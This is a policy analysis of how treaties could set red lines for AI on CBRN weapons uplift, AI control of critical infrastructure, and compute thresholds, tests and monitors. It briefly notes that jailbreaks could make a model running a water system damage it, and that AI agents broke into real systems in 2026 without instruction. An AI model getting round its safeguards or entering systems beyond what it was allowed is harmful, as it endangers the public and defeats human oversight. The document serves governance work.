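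The best laboratory evidence comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups of roughly equal size, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet, and asked both to carry out a series of biology tasks by hand. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

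The result is reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slightly hindering novices to helping them a great deal.

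The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result may already be out of date. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises an analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of transcripts from what appears to be the same trial. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. A better chatbot would do little about a lack of skill, but more accurate advice could make a large difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

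A newer study covered more kinds of weapon but involved no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little training to write attack plans for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. One group had only a search engine, and another had an AI model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second, so the researchers could distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

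Graders rated some of the AI-assisted plans as comparable to instruction from an expert, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, which the treaties leave out. Perhaps a search engine was already good enough for writing plans for the other weapons, or neither tool was. A written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, and the graders had to estimate whether each plan would work. Most of the authors worked at Amazon, which tested the model before release, so the study should not replace an independent one.

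An earlier RAND trial, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, compared fifteen teams planning biological attacks and found no significant benefit from models available in summer 2023. Together, the studies don't show that models had made biological weapons much easier for novices, but none can rule this out for the models of late 2026. They also provide little evidence about experts, who may need help with only one difficult step. This favours a conditional duty over a rule that assumes every capable model is dangerous. A conditional duty would place little burden on the developer of a model that gives no significant help.

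### Wording for the developer's duty

Participants in the Athens Roundtable's London session discussed a direct prohibition, under which AI systems would be "strictly forbidden" from producing information or instructions that could help malicious actors develop CBRN weapons. The Future Society gives technical guardrails against generating chemical formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences as one way to implement it. The aim is reasonable, but the wording is too broad. Medical researchers ask for molecular structures and protein sequences every day, and malicious users can't be identified from their questions alone. A developer would also be in breach after one prohibited answer out of billions, even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

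A narrower clause could require each party to forbid anyone under its jurisdiction from releasing a model that they know, or have reason to know, gives substantial help, beyond what public sources offer, in making or using a CBRN weapon. "Reason to know" comes from the British act, and with it prosecutors would not have to find a particular terrorist in the developer's records. Naming all four kinds of weapon would close the gap for radiological weapons.

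The comparison with public sources protects ordinary science, but a treaty should count only sources other than AI models, as California's SB 53 does. Otherwise, the first company to release a dangerous model makes it legal for everyone else to release one too.

"Reason to know" also favors companies that never test their models, because they have less reason to know what those models can do. The clause therefore works only alongside a duty to test. The test must also match how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fairly count the filters it has added, but anyone who downloads a model's weights may be able to remove them. Companies already define CBRN capability levels for their own models, but a treaty that relied on those levels would again let each developer decide what counts as substantial help.

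The clause should also cover help to experts, not only to novices. The London participants described the risk mainly as AI giving inexperienced people expertise they lack, and both 2026 studies recruited such people. A design tool that only a trained biologist can use would pass a test that measures help to novices, but it could be more dangerous than a tool that novices can use.

### Interpreting old treaties or making a new one

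Some of the London participants preferred to rely on the existing conventions because they feared a new treaty might be weaker. They proposed strategic litigation and rulings by international courts, which would not require a ratification campaign. This approach works well for state programmes, since the conventions' prohibitions already apply to them. Judges would have to go beyond interpreting the conventions to cover AI developers, because the conventions don't require companies to test or withhold a product.

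It is also unclear which court would hear the case. Neither the BWC nor the NPT gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, and under the CWC both sides must agree to refer a dispute to it. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

A more practical route is for the treaties' members to agree at their meetings on how to interpret the existing text. In 1996, the parties to the BWC agreed that using biological weapons violates Article I, although the article does not mention use. They could likewise agree that the duty to "prohibit and prevent" includes controls on AI models that would help someone make a weapon. Such an agreement counts when lawyers interpret the treaty. National parliaments would not have to ratify it, but they would still have to write the controls into domestic law.

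The next opportunity is the BWC's Tenth Review Conference in 2027, but the parties are having trouble with less ambitious plans. Their talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and ended without agreement in 2001. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session, the group's members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus and agreement on each part is provisional until all states accept the whole. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

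The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. States will then meet from 14 to 16 December to choose dates for the review conference. The one after it is not due until 2032. If the group succeeds, states would get a permanent body to review science and technology, which could report on AI every year, but only further talks on verification. An Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", CBW Events reports.

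American policy makes the outcome harder to predict. In September 2025, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help states compare information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to. The American doubts in Geneva a year later support this more cautious view.

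Verification would be difficult even with full American support. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) warns that pathogen lists and facility inspections are increasingly inadequate. They are even less suited to checking whether AI developers comply, because the evidence would be in a company's test results rather than a laboratory.

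The NPT's 2026 review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), and the next one is about five years away. The CWC is more promising because its members meet every year, its ban on assistance covers help to anyone, and its members can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. An interpretation adopted over objections would carry less legal weight, but no single government could block it. Any interpretation of the CWC would apply only to chemical weapons, including toxins.

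In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubts that an agreement can be reached soon and describes calls for one on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He thinks an agreement requires a shared sense of threat, a shared wish to act on it, and few participants. He finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks seriously and suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Controls are also hard to design because biological equipment has ordinary uses, and earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries.

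Lewis also argues that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but no easier to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. These risks would deter most armies, but perhaps not someone who expects to die. He wrongly claims that attackers have used them only in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. His political argument is stronger, because the appeals and declarations of the following autumn attracted many governments but produced no commitment from the United States or China to restrict models that help with weapons.

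Like the London participants, Lewis wants to ask what governments should add to agreements such as the BWC, so he is closer to them than his tone suggests. They disagree about who can make the additions. The participants hoped that courts could do it without waiting for the great powers, whereas Lewis thinks nothing will work without the leaders of the main nuclear powers.

The Security Council could satisfy part of Lewis's demand. He rejects starting at the United Nations because it has too many members, but the Council has only fifteen, and the five with a veto are the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every country to impose the developer's duty, including countries outside the BWC, without ratification. Some governments complained in 2004 that the Council was legislating for the whole world, and they would probably do so again. A veto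 by China, Russia or the United States would end the attempt, but without those three even an ordinary treaty would have little effect on the most capable models.

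## Drafting a limit on AI in critical infrastructure

An electricity company might put an AI system in charge of its grid, or someone might use an AI system to attack the grid. Both are risks to critical infrastructure, but only the company has the right to operate the grid, so a clause written for one risk will usually miss the other. Regulators have set conditions on putting AI in control of infrastructure but have not banned it, which fits the finding by Schwab and colleagues that none of the prohibitions they mapped covers it. Plenty of older law covers attacks, but little of it applies to the company that built the AI system.

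### Two clauses or one

The experts at the Athens Roundtable's London session put the two dangers in separate domains. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, by contrast, mentions infrastructure only in its example on cyber misuse, which would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Supporters of the campaign also addressed the other danger in a companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which lists operating critical infrastructure without human oversight among the uses to forbid.

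A treaty that treats critical infrastructure as a branch of offensive cyber would leave out utilities that install AI systems themselves. Cybercrime law punishes people who enter or disrupt a computer system "without right", and an AI system that a utility installed acts with the utility's permission. Separate clauses for attackers and utilities would cover both, but would involve more ministries. Justice officials usually negotiate about crime, while energy and finance ministries would want a say over how their own sectors run.

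Neither list offers finished wording on attacks. The London participants named them as a risk, but the cyber red lines they discussed would ban models capable of hidden communication and restrict outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. A company could obey both rules and still release a model able to shut down a grid. The Global Call's example covers release, but its organisers don't define "uncontrolled", and their list of what the ban includes "at minimum" names kinds of attack, such as tricking large numbers of people into giving up their passwords. Treaty drafters would have to specify whether the release or the attack is the breach.

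The two dangers overlap when a large language model runs infrastructure such as a water system. The London participants argued that these models are inherently prone to jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and that no safeguard can stop all of them. An attacker would only need a jailbreak to make the model damage the system. An attack clause would punish the attacker afterwards, but only a control clause would have prevented the model from running the system.

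### Conditions on AI in control

The EU AI Act allows AI to run infrastructure but puts conditions on some of these systems. Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry does not cover financial markets, which the London participants included.

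The term "safety component" is a poor fit for a system that runs a grid, because *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. The wider definition in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, so a grid controller should qualify. However, the same regulation exempts systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A utility could argue that its controller only optimises performance, and the regulator would then have to show that a failure would endanger health and safety.

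The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page based on draft guidelines, show how hard the line is to draw. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, and therefore legal if it meets the conditions, so the Act does not forbid autonomous control. None of the electricity examples describes a system that operates grid equipment by itself. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown is high-risk, while one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, though the difference is hard to see. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it finds no direct link to the harm, although it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft test "a narrow gateway".

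The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to allow for human oversight. The supplier must enable the people in charge to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The oversight has to match the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some systems will act autonomously. Under the article's strictest rule, two competent people must normally confirm an AI system's biometric identification of someone before anyone acts on it, but no such confirmation is required before an AI system cuts off a city's power.

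According to the National Law Review, the 2026 amendment postponed even these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that switches on an AI controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

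South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, if the system could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator must have a risk management plan, provide for human supervision and keep records. The Act does not forbid autonomous control either. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

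National cyber agencies have come closest to a prohibition. In December 2025, the American and Australian agencies and their partners in five other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to ensure that equipment fails safely if the AI fails. They also warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. The guidance is not binding, but it shows negotiators that specialists in several governments already favour a limit on one type of system.

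### Law against attacks

In 2015, a group of government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The UN General Assembly endorsed the experts' report on 23 December that year. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A drafter can use the norm as an agreed description of the harm, but it has not restrained even the governments that wrote it.

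The Budapest Convention of 2001, a binding Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, requires each party to make it a crime to break into a computer system or seriously hinder its operation. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains similar offences. It mentions critical information infrastructure only as an aggravating circumstance that states may choose to recognise. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and does not appear to have reached that number. The United States, a party to the Budapest Convention, did not sign in Hanoi. China did, but it is not a party to the Budapest Convention.

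| Text | Who must comply | Does it reach an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UN norm of 2015 | States, voluntarily | No |
| Budapest Convention | States, which must punish people and companies | Only one that intends its product for crime |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | The same, once it is in force | Only one that intends its product for crime |

Both treaties have an article on hacking tools, which makes it a crime to produce or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the person intends someone to use it that way. This does not cover developers of general-purpose models, because the models are not made primarily for crime and the developers do not intend that use. The articles also rightly protect tools for authorised testing, since defenders need to find the same weaknesses as attackers. The intent requirement is an obstacle even when there is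 no criminal customer, as when AI agents got into real systems in 2026 although nobody had told them to. Another of the 2015 norms, under which states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, comes closer to covering developers, but it too is voluntary and does not define a malicious tool.

The ban on AI-generated intimate images that the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026 contains wording that a drafter could borrow to cover developers without criminal intent. A company may not supply a system whose purpose is to produce such images. It also may not supply a system if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design or capabilities, producing them requires no significant modification, and the company has not built in adequate safeguards.

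The same structure would work for attacks on infrastructure. Each party would forbid companies to supply an AI system without adequate precautions, including control over who can use it, if a disabling attack is a foreseeable and repeatable result of the system's capabilities. A security firm could still get access to a powerful hacking agent after a background check. The clause would also give "uncontrolled release" a meaning that a court could apply. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would struggle to comply, since it can't choose its users. Governments that want open models will resist the clause. The parties would still have to agree on what precautions are adequate.

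### A grid that acts before its operators can

One red line discussed in London would ensure that "AI can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". This is too broad because some actions on an electricity grid must happen faster than a person can approve them. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a device called a protective relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker, all in about a tenth of a second. If the relay had to wait for an operator's approval, the equipment would begin to burn.

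Grid operators also have to balance supply and demand at every moment. If a large power station fails, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to prevent a wider collapse. Even this can be too slow, as on 28 April 2025, when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses of generation, although automatic disconnection had begun. EU rules of 2017 require grid operators to have this equipment, and a ban on all autonomous control would make it illegal to use it.

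The London wording covers only AI, and by most definitions a relay with fixed settings is not AI. What is legal would then depend on the definition. A list that the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, for bodies that certify AI systems, includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. Grid operators have used optimisation software for decades to decide how much each power station should produce. Engineers are also developing relays that use machine learning to tell real faults from harmless disturbances. Under a flat ban, a utility could keep an old relay but not replace it with a more accurate one that uses machine learning. In finance, the ban would affect trading programs that place orders in less than a thousandth of a second.

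### Three narrower wordings

A drafter could limit the ban by type of system and forbid utilities to let general-purpose models send commands to control equipment. This would leave relays unaffected, directly address the worry about jailbreaks, and match the cyber agencies' advice on language models. Inspectors could also check compliance fairly easily, especially if utilities had to keep a software bill of materials (a list of a system's components), as the London participants recommended.

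However, this wording would allow a purpose-built AI system to run an entire national grid, even if its decisions were as hard to explain as a language model's. A utility could also get around it by having a general-purpose model write new settings overnight and ordinary software load them in the morning. To prevent this, the clause should cover settings as well as commands, unless a qualified engineer has checked them.

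Another possibility is to require a person's approval before any action that cannot be reversed. A relay could still open a breaker without approval, because someone can close it again. The treaty would do better to judge reversibility by the action an AI system takes than by the result. Schwab and colleagues take from the OECD a definition of serious AI incidents that includes "serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure", which describes a result. If a drafter reused this wording, the blackout in Spain and Portugal might not qualify, because power was back almost everywhere within a day and the disruption was arguably reversible, although several people died.

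Even then, reversible steps can add up to permanent damage. In a 2007 experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, engineers damaged a large diesel generator beyond repair by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments, although each breaker movement was reversible. The wording would have to cover a series of actions as well as single ones. It would still allow an AI system to black out a city every evening if power was restored each time.

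The third option is to allow an AI system to act if a person can override it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does. This is the easiest option for industry to accept because it permits almost any system that has a stop button. An operator can disable a relay or close its breaker only after the relay has acted, so "override" has to include reversing an action afterwards. Under that definition, an AI system could run the whole grid while its supervisors watched. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert complaining that too many people treat a human overseer as a cure for everything. Operators who have watched a system work well for three years are unlikely to overrule it within seconds.

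Stopping the system can also be dangerous. The Global Call's termination principle would prohibit AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. But a grid needs constant balancing, so if its controller stops, another system or a person has to take over at once. Article 14's "safe state" is a better requirement, though on a grid that state may depend on staff who still know how to run it themselves. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility that has replaced those crews with an AI system could shut the system down, but would have nobody to run the grid afterward.

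| System | Flat ban | By type | By reversibility | By override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay with fixed settings | Legal only if it does not count as AI | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Relay that uses machine learning | Banned | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Purpose-built AI running a national grid | Banned | Legal | Legal until an action could do permanent damage | Legal with a stop button |
| General-purpose model switching power lines | Banned | Banned | Legal until an action could do permanent damage | Legal with a stop button |
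| Any AI whose advice the operator always approves | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |

No wording deals with the rubber-stamping in the last row. For the other rows, combining tests works better than using one. Each party could require its utilities to keep general-purpose models from commanding equipment directly. Other AI systems could act alone if staff can overrule them and have shown in regular drills that the service can run without those systems. But a person would have to approve any action, or series of actions, that could destroy equipment or cut off many customers.

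Relays would need an exception from the approval rule, since waiting for a person would allow the damage they prevent. If the exception covered every urgent action, a utility could call all its decisions urgent. It should apply only to equipment with a single protective task, whose settings engineers have approved in advance. For actions that are not urgent but could do lasting damage, the drafter could borrow the AI Act's rule on biometric identification and require two people to confirm them.

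### Why governments may refuse to limit themselves

The London participants expected resistance from governments that want to modernise. The Future Society reports a concern that adopting AI too slowly in infrastructure could cause major economic and social harm, which may make some governments hesitate to put strict limits on their own systems. Many states own their grid or water company, so they would in effect be regulating themselves.

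The EU's recent decisions support this prediction. Its legislators postponed the oversight duties for infrastructure by sixteen months and exempted most systems already in use. They also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many AI systems built on the supplier's own general-purpose model, but left those in critical infrastructure to national authorities. EU members that would not give the Commission this supervision are unlikely to give it to a new international body.

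The objection also raises the question of why a treaty is needed. A country that lets an unreliable AI system run its water supply mainly endangers its own people, so it already has a strong reason to be careful. The case for a treaty is stronger where damage can cross borders, as on Europe's connected grids or in financial markets. A drafter could limit the control clause to such shared systems, which would leave out most water companies but make the clause much easier to defend.

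The best reply on cost is that the narrow wordings forbid very little of what utilities now want from AI. The European Commission's examples of these uses include forecasting demand, predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, warning of outages and checking photographs of newly installed meters. In all of them, the AI system informs a decision or advises a person, so the combined clause would still allow them. Utilities would have to pay for drills and for staff able to take over, but a careful utility needs both anyway in case of a cyberattack.

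Governments of countries without a frontier AI developer also have a self-interested reason to agree to a limit. The London participants worried that if outside companies' models had direct access to power grids or financial systems, critical national resources could be redirected, by design or by accident. Most countries would buy those models from American or Chinese companies, which could change or withdraw them. A common limit would let a small country refuse such a product without appearing hostile to the supplier or its government.

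This reply will weaken if AI control becomes much better than the alternatives. A grid with millions of solar panels, batteries and electric cars may need more decisions per second than human operators can supervise, and a country that insisted on human approval might then have higher bills or more blackouts. The parties could review the clause every few years and allow a type of system once it has a long safety record under supervision. They should lift the ban on general-purpose models last, because a good record in normal operation is weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone trying to manipulate it.

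## Setting the threshold, the test and the monitor

The clauses proposed so far contain words that an inspector could not apply. They bar a developer from releasing a model that gives "substantial" help with a weapon, and they require a company to take "adequate" precautions before it supplies a hacking agent. Nobody can establish a breach of these clauses until negotiators have agreed on six elements: the thing forbidden, the threshold at which the ban applies, the test for whether that threshold has been reached, the monitor who runs or checks the test, the consequence of a breach, and the exceptions. The laws that Schwab and colleagues mapped provide the least guidance on the threshold, the test and the monitor.

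| Element | What the twenty jurisdictions offer |
|---|---|
| Thing forbidden | 127 prohibitions, few of them in the three domains |
| Threshold | No capability threshold in any prohibition |
| Test | Two provisions on CBRN-style uplift testing, four on testing whether people can stop a system |
| Monitor | Nothing in 56 percent of the prohibitions |
| Consequence | Fines and withdrawal orders in the EU, but none stated in 19 of 27 provisions on incident reporting |
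| Exceptions | Exemptions for defence and national security in many laws |

### One model and four compute thresholds

Most numerical thresholds in national law measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They trigger duties to assess and report, not bans. In the sample, only the EU and South Korea use such a threshold to decide which general-purpose models a law covers.

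Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 21 trillion tokens (fragments of words). For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the two figures and then multiplying by six:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. This model used five times that amount, so its developer has to meet the duties in Article 55. South Korea's class of "high-performance AI" starts at 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), so the model falls outside it, having used half that amount.

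| Text | Threshold in operations | Effect on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Systemic risk presumed |
| South Korea's decree | At least 10²⁶, plus the minister's criteria | Outside the high-performance class |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | More than 10²⁴ | Illegal to train |

Under South Korea's draft decree, as described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, a model must also meet criteria that the science minister publishes, based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. On this reading, even a model above 10²⁶ could fall outside the rule. The law firm Baker Botts instead describes the drafts of September 2025 as covering systems above 10²⁶ "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". If that is right,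 the ministry could include the example model despite its size. A treaty that borrowed the Korean formula would need to specify whether the risk criteria narrow or widen the class of models covered.

### Why compute is a poor measure and drafters still use it

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and a fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then in just over two years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶.

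The number also leaves out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Software tools and more time to reason can improve a finished model's answers without adding to its training compute. A specialised biology model can be dangerous in a laboratory even if it took far less compute to train than a chatbot. Developers can also use a large model to produce a smaller one with many of the same abilities. Under the EU's guidelines, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A treaty could apply the same rule to its own threshold.

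Drafters still use compute because a developer knows early how much a model will need. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the recitals of the AI Act state that training takes considerable planning, so providers should know before they finish training that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore require preparations for a test before the model exists, which is more notice than any capability test can give.

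Large training runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve about 40 percent of that. Training the example model would take three months on 16,000 such chips. It would take about 250 years on the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

Inspectors would still need the developer's records. Baker Botts reports that South Korea's draft guidelines allow compute to be measured by a theoretical calculation like the one above, by statistical estimates, or from hardware logs. Without the developer's records, even the number of models above a threshold is uncertain. The Asia Business Daily reported in an article on the draft decree that no model anywhere yet met the Korean standard, although independent estimates had already put xAI's Grok 3 above it. According to Schwab and colleagues,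 researchers are developing hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify compute without exposing a model's weights.

The EU sensibly treats its compute threshold as a presumption. A provider above the threshold can contest its classification by showing what its model can do, and the Commission can designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or impact. A treaty could copy this arrangement and use compute to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide which models nobody may release.

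The threshold also has to be easy to change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a treaty could allow similar updates by putting the number in an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, so governments do not have to ratify each change.

### Capability levels that companies write

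Companies have already written capability thresholds, which national prohibitions lack. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls its levels High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

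These definitions contain three things a treaty needs: the person who gets help, the kind of weapon, and a baseline for comparison. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 is especially useful because it predates capable chatbots.

The levels are less useful for comparing companies. Gupta and colleagues find that developers' frameworks agree on using thresholds but differ substantially in how they apply and test them. They also cite STREAM, a reporting standard whose creators found that no model report met its criteria for chemical and biological tests. An outsider who reads two companies' reports therefore cannot reliably tell which model is more dangerous.

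Each company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, because CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons, and a model can help significantly with known weapons without reaching it. But a government would have to trust the company to draw the line between the two.

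Reaching a level does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities on 1 September 2026 and began a limited release two days later. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The level triggered safeguards, which may be the right response, but a drafter who wants a red line cannot assume that a "Critical" rating prohibits release.

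Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a treaty had referred to each developer's current policy, Anthropic would have changed its own treaty obligations without any government's consent.

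Companies have a fair reason to want this freedom, since evidence about models changes faster than treaties do. But the drafter can use their work without giving them control of the text. The annex could copy the companies' best wording as of a given date, and only the parties could amend it afterwards.

### A test that a model can fail

Governments ask for tests far more often than they say what counts as failing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, place requirements on the company that built the model. Safety testing is the most common kind of test, with 21 provisions, and most of these specify neither a benchmark nor a failing result.

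Tests of human uplift appear in two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and AISI's description of how it evaluates models. Neither binds developers who have not agreed to it.

For now, a treaty has to set its threshold by what a model can do. Its drafters might prefer to set a maximum probability of catastrophe, as safety engineers do for nuclear reactors, but that is not yet possible for AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a component might fail and estimate how likely each one is, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different purposes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the EU's Code requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods.

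The criteria behind the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues show what such a threshold must specify. For chemical and biological weapons, a non-expert is someone who has completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree. The planned attack must aim for at least 100 casualties. The improvement over public tools must be statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Whether a model crosses a red line can depend on the criterion the treaty uses. Based on the study's results, the model might have crossed the line in all four weapons domains if the criterion were expert-level instructions, but it would have crossed it only for radiological weapons if the criterion were a material improvement in people's plans.

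A treaty also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a test result is uncertain. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the plausible range for novices' success with AI ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Suppose the parties forbid a model that doubles the chance of success. This model would pass if a regulator had to prove a breach, because the result is consistent with no improvement, but it would fail if the developer had to prove that the improvement was less than double, because the range extends above two.

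The first rule gives developers a reason to run small trials, since a trial with few people rarely proves anything. The completion rate among novices without AI was 6.6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Under the second rule, the developer has to pay for a trial large enough to clear its model. Such trials are expensive, so the treaty should require a cheaper screening test first and a full trial only for models that do well on it.

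Tests of whether people can stop a system raise a similar problem. If a model shuts down when ordered in all 100 trials, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails to shut down less than about 3 percent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result still holds only for the test conditions.

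### Nobody assigned to look

About 71 of the 127 prohibitions (56 percent) do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the remaining 56 or so, over half leave monitoring to the regulated party, 30 percent do not clearly name anyone, and only 14 percent (about eight prohibitions) name an outside monitor. Schwab and colleagues mention an accredited certification body in Dubai's financial free zone, a ministry buying AI in Japan, sector authorities and police in Taiwan, and a returning officer in Singapore.

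Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no means of detection, compared with about half of the rest. Absolute bans are mostly in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or concern for reputation, while conditional bans are mostly in regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

Enforcement can rely on complaints when there is a victim. A person who finds a fake intimate image of herself online can go to the police, but a model that could help make a nerve agent has no victim to complain until someone uses it. A drafter who copies the form of an absolute criminal ban into a treaty would therefore have to add a monitor that the original ban didn't need.

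Some organisations can already do this work. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, test frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators report that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to run tests. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. That contract is a useful model for a treaty body, which could hire specialists instead of building its own laboratory.

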